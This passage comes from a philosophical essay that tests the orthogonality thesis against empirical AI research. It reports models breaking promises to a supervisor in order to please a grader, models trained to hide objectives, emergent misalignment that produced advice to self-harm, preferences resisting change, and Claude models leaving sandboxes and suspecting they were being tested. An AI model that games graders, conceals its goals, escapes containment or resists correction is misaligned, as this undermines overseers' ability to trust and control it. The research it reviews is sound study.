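The premise about competitiveness is doubtful. A paperclip maximiser that understood its situation could put off making paperclips and devote itself to growth for as long as it had rivals. The essay replies that this shows only that an agent can pursue knowledge as a means, not that its goal would survive long reflection and big changes in its view of the world. That is a fair concern, but a mind would also have to preserve the concept of "intelligence" through such changes, and the essay doesn't explain why that would be easier than preserving "paperclip".

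A commenter doubted that selection favours intelligence at all, since ants are enormously successful without much of it. The commenter added that machines that can easily copy themselves and steal useful tricks from one another might do best as huge numbers of fast, simple agents. The essay's author answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than they could adapt. This answer works only if the competition is for control, because ants are a good counterexample if it is just for numbers.

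The essay accepts that the dispute depends largely on whether competition could end early. A machine with a stupid goal needs to win only once if it can then prevent any rival from arising. The author replies that keeping that position forever would take constant thought, so the pressure to be intelligent would continue. It probably would, but a machine that needs intelligence to stay in power doesn't have to want it for its own sake, and if it doesn't, no rival is left to replace it.

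To its credit, the essay says what would make its author less confident. This would happen if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, if machines that could modify themselves protected whatever goals they inherited, or if, in complex environments, agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat agents that optimised for intelligence.

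## What trained AI models show that reasoning alone cannot

In 1799 the English naturalist George Shaw examined the dried skin of a platypus and wondered whether someone had joined a duck's bill to a mammal's body. Nobody could have answered him by analysing the idea of such an animal. Because whatever is actual is possible, one real platypus proved that such an animal can exist, without anyone first having to check the description for contradictions.

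Whatever is true is possible, which logicians write as p → ◇p, where ◇ stands for "it is possible that". This rule is a priori, but anyone who applies it to animals or machines needs to observe that p is true. Such an observation also establishes more than a consistency proof or the AIXI formula does, since a working paperclip maximiser would show that such a machine is logically, physically and practically possible.

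To prove that high intelligence can be combined with a final goal of making paperclips, a machine would have to be highly intelligent and have that final goal. Researchers can observe what an AI model does, but its behavior may not reveal its final goal, because different goals can lead to the same conduct. For example, a machine whose final goal concerns paperclips could repair a village pump just as a kind machine would.

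### Inferring a goal from conduct

Developers train a language model, which is a neural network, first to predict text and then to act as an assistant. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims at what they intend will give the same answers as one that aims at a high score from the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these two kinds of model apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

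Researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, while the leadership of OpenAI, the developer, prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 model | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
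|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents should have made little difference if the late version's goal had been only to finish tasks or to be honest, and the gap should have run the other way if its goal had been to follow the leadership's wishes. The result is therefore unusually good evidence of what the model was responding to. Both versions came from a training run for capability that included no safety training, and the gap widened from 16 to 78 points during the run. Over that range, at least, more capability training did not bring the model closer to what its makers wanted.

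The experiment still doesn't identify a final goal. An agent might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to avoid being modified before it can pursue something else, and Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both. They also attribute the tendency to a model in a particular kind of situation. The same model might think about graders during coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

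### Implanting an odd aim

Researchers can also train a model towards a chosen aim, so that they know what it was trained to pursue. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the way developers reward it, and then to conceal this. Three of four teams of human investigators identified the hidden objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 14 behaviours and 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. The behaviours included becoming increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects, secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and steering users into emotional attachment. Some models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing an AI that had it. Further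 training then taught the models not to confess. In test scenarios, each of the 56 showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

Versions based on a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B, did less well in an independent check. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, a November 2026 paper, found that only 7 of 13 showed their trained behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and did so clearly more often than the original Qwen.

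Whether such models keep their abilities matters for the strong form of the thesis, which says that an odd goal need not bring any extra disadvantage. Sheshadri and colleagues found that three of their models retained 95.4% of the original's performance on average in tests of following instructions, though they sometimes wandered off topic or invented facts. This is encouraging but limited evidence. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) lists five things that researchers should measure in such models, including general knowledge and the quality of ordinary conversation. It credits both Marks's project and AuditBench with measuring only one of the five, how reliably the model shows the behaviour.

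Wang and colleagues' own experiments are more useful here because they keep the behaviour fixed and vary the training. The team started with 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for deciding whether to buy a car. In general conversation, these scored about 86% as well as the original model. The team then trained new models on the same rules with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, which restored much of the lost quality. So a good part of the loss came from how the rules were first trained in. One would expect this if the strong form were true, though a rule about buying cars is undemanding and the models were tiny by current standards.

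A defender of orthogonality can reasonably cite this work as evidence that people can give a fairly capable system strange dispositions without ruining it. It is harder to say that any of these systems has a strange final goal. Sheshadri's models learned to play a fictitious AI called PRISM-4, and the researchers told them in every test that they were PRISM-4. They may have played that role without sharing its goals, as an actor can play a miser without caring about money. To show that a model cares about the dignity of objects for its own sake, one would want to see it give up other things for that dignity and find new ways to protect objects when the old ones failed, all without being assigned the role. Few tests are this demanding, and the apparent goals may still turn out to be only part of a role.

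### Narrow training with broad effects

People could replace the utility function of the machine with the paperclip press without touching anything else, but in trained models, changing one habit can alter many others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, only on examples of insecure computer code. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence to make quick cash, and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

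If goals in trained models come in bundles, some combinations may be hard to produce, such as carelessness about security with consideration about everything else. But a link between one goal and another is different from a link between goals and intelligence. Suppose every possible mind were either kind in all respects or cruel in all respects. Both sorts could still exist at every level of intelligence, so greater intelligence would not make kindness more likely, although most of the goals the orthogonality thesis covers would be impossible.

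Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested the effect on a larger scale. They trained eight downloadable models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattering agreement, using 3,202 test items. They left out items from the subject that a model had trained on, since bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice is no surprise. For each behaviour, they calculated:

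shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A model that went from deceiving people 20% of the time to 60% would have a shift of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Twelve of the 13 datasets also had a comparison model trained on the same prompts with good answers, and these models hardly shifted.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its susceptibility. The average shift ran from 0.565 for a Ministral model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 0.001 for a Qwen model with 27 billion. Two Gemma models, one three times the size of the other, almost tied at 0.22. Size is only a rough measure of ability, and the training method could not modify some parts of the Qwen model, which may explain its low shift. Still, the results support neither the idea that greater ability protects a model from acquiring bad conduct nor the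 idea that it makes bad conduct more likely.

They also show that a model's behaviours do not all change together, even though they do not change one at a time. Among pairs of trained models that gave bad answers equally often to Betley's original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Training on insecure code, which had dramatic effects on GPT-4o, produced an average bad-answer rate of zero on those questions across the eight downloadable models, even though it made them more discriminatory.

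Other follow-up work suggests that the bundles depend on details of the training and on what the model was like beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to undo the effect almost at once, but no longer did after the researchers evened out superficial differences between the good and bad training data. The paper concludes that earlier accounts may partly reflect quirks of the datasets. That makes it risky to treat the bundles as a general fact about minds.

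A further reason to doubt that these models are agents with terrible goals is that their answers can be inconsistent. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models each of 175 clear questions 20 times and had another model sort the answers into positions that no single person could sincerely hold together. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A model trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4, and when asked to describe itself 20 times, it gave five incompatible identities.

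Another of their models was trained on harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. Other researchers had described it as adopting Hitler's persona, but Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was. It scored 95% on a standard arithmetic test, compared with 94% for the original model and 78% for the insecure-code model. A final goal has to last long enough to guide a plan. A system that describes itself differently each time may have harmful habits without any final goal, and in that case its existence doesn't prove that a brilliant agent with a harmful final goal is possible.

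The contradictions may not be inevitable. When Graham and colleagues mixed harmless data into the training of models with a political slant, the models became as consistent as the original model, though they ran only a few such trials.

### Preferences that converge

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the result that looks most like evidence for convergence. The researchers gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which one each model preferred. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders.

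They then looked for a utility function that would account for the choices. Their method gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns the size of the gap into a probability. If x averages 1, y averages 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%.

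A utility function fitted the choices of more capable models better. Circular preferences also became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. The utilities of more capable models, as judged by a general knowledge exam, resembled one another more closely.

Taken at face value, this counts against the statistical reading, since you could partly predict a model's preferences from its exam score. It does not count against the weak form, and it is not clear that ability caused the resemblance. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models grow alike because they learn from overlapping text. If so, more capable models agree more because they have absorbed more of the same text, and they would agree on different things if the text had been different. Separating the two explanations would require equally capable models that had learned from very different material.

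One of their own experiments suggests that the shared preferences are not a fixed consequence of ability. They gave a small Llama model a little extra training to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

Without such training, the models developed preferences that most people would not call good. By the researchers' calculation, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. More capable models had less of a preference for outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, but they were also more opposed to having their current preferences reversed in future, as one would predict from Gandhi's refusal of the pill. These mixed results offer only limited support to critics of orthogonality who hope that intelligence leads to goodness.

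It is also doubtful how far these answers reflect preferences. Graham and colleagues report that when other researchers added a neutral option to the choice between nationalities, GPT-4o took it every time. They suggest that some of the earlier answers, given when the model had to pick A or B, came from indifference. They also cite findings that models often fail to prefer an improved version of an option they had chosen, and that stated preferences do not predict how models behave on real tasks. So the study measured answers to forced-choice questions, and inferring final goals from those answers requires further evidence.

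### Capability and conduct in successive Claude models

Anthropic tests whether its Claude models will break out of a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment they are supposed to stay inside. Its researchers deliberately weaken the sandbox and give the model tasks, most of which it can solve only by getting out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1%.

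The later model was also more capable, so a loss of ability does not explain its better behavior. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the independent evaluator METR, which judged the new model to be a substantial step above the previous version on tasks whose results people can check. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports a 14.4% improvement over Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's test of how many of 1,829 known software flaws a model can rediscover.

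| Model | Known flaws rediscovered | Went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | about 78% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 89.6% | 3.1% |

Someone who looked only at the Mythos models might conclude that ability brings good behaviour, since the newer one is better at both. Opus 5.5 spoils that story. It finds flaws only slightly better than Mythos 5.1 and leaves the sandbox about a sixth as often, while Mythos 5.2 finds clearly more flaws than Opus and leaves at almost the same rate. On this evidence, capability and conduct can vary separately. (The gap between Opus and Mythos 5.2 in the middle column may flatter Mythos, as Anthropic rates the two about equal on its other tests of this skill.)

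None of this shows what goals the models have. Anthropic says that unwanted actions its monitoring caught in real use, around the time of Mythos 5.1, were aimed at completing the user's task and not at any independent goal. If the same is true in the sandbox, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 may have much the same goal but differ in which limits they respect while pursuing it.

Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than most earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which a model sided with users over the grader because it thought graders would reward this. A low rate of breaking limits in the sandbox could therefore come from respect for those limits or from correctly guessing that it was being tested.

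Three models from one company also cannot support the statistical reading. Anthropic chose what to train for, and a developer that wanted a model to break out of sandboxes could presumably have raised the rate instead. The comparison is better evidence of how much developers can change a model's behavior than of which behavior tends to accompany intelligence.

### Any goal and any level of intelligence

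If later experiments removed every doubt about final goals and showed that all 14 of Sheshadri's behaviours were goals the models really had, they would prove the weak form for those 14 goals at those models' level of intelligence, but not for the infinitely many other goals.

Testing a random sample of goals could help a little. If a fraction f of all goals were impossible to combine with intelligence, the chance that 14 randomly chosen goals would all succeed is (1 − f)^14. When f is 19%, that chance is still about 5%, so 14 successes out of 14 would leave it quite credible that a sixth of all goals cannot be combined with intelligence. With a thousand successes out of a thousand, the value of f that gives a 5% chance falls to about 0.3%, which might be low enough for a thesis that allows exceptions. But the calculation requires a random sample, and researchers choose behaviours that they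 can describe in a sentence and demonstrate in a conversation, which excludes any goal that nobody can describe. Picking a goal at random is also ambiguous, like drawing a random line across a circle, because the probabilities depend on the method of selection.

Intelligence raises a different difficulty, because the cases of interest are systems more intelligent than any yet tested. Someone who had only ever heated water to 90 °C would have consistent evidence that it stays liquid as it gets hotter. Wei Dai's suggestion about philosophical ability is hard to test for the same reason. If agents settle on one particular goal only above some level of ability, then models below that level will show no sign of it, however many of them people test. A trend towards similar preferences could also stop or reverse among systems that learn less from human writing.

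The systems people have tested for strange aims are already much less capable than the best ones. Llama 3.3 70B can hold a conversation and write ordinary code. Mediasat reports that a team of 1,000 agents running on Claude Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Evidence that one can implant an odd aim in Llama is weak evidence about Fable, and weaker still about a system that surpasses Fable by the same margin.

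Experiments can still weaken the opposing view. A critic who thinks that intelligence above some level guarantees good goals has to raise that level each time researchers find a more capable system with a bad final goal. Experiments can never refute the view entirely, since the critic can always place the level above the best system so far. But a critic who keeps raising it without a theory of why it should be there can say less and less about the machines that people are building. For those machines, evidence about training is already narrowing the range of goals that anyone has reason to expect, as Armstrong predicted.
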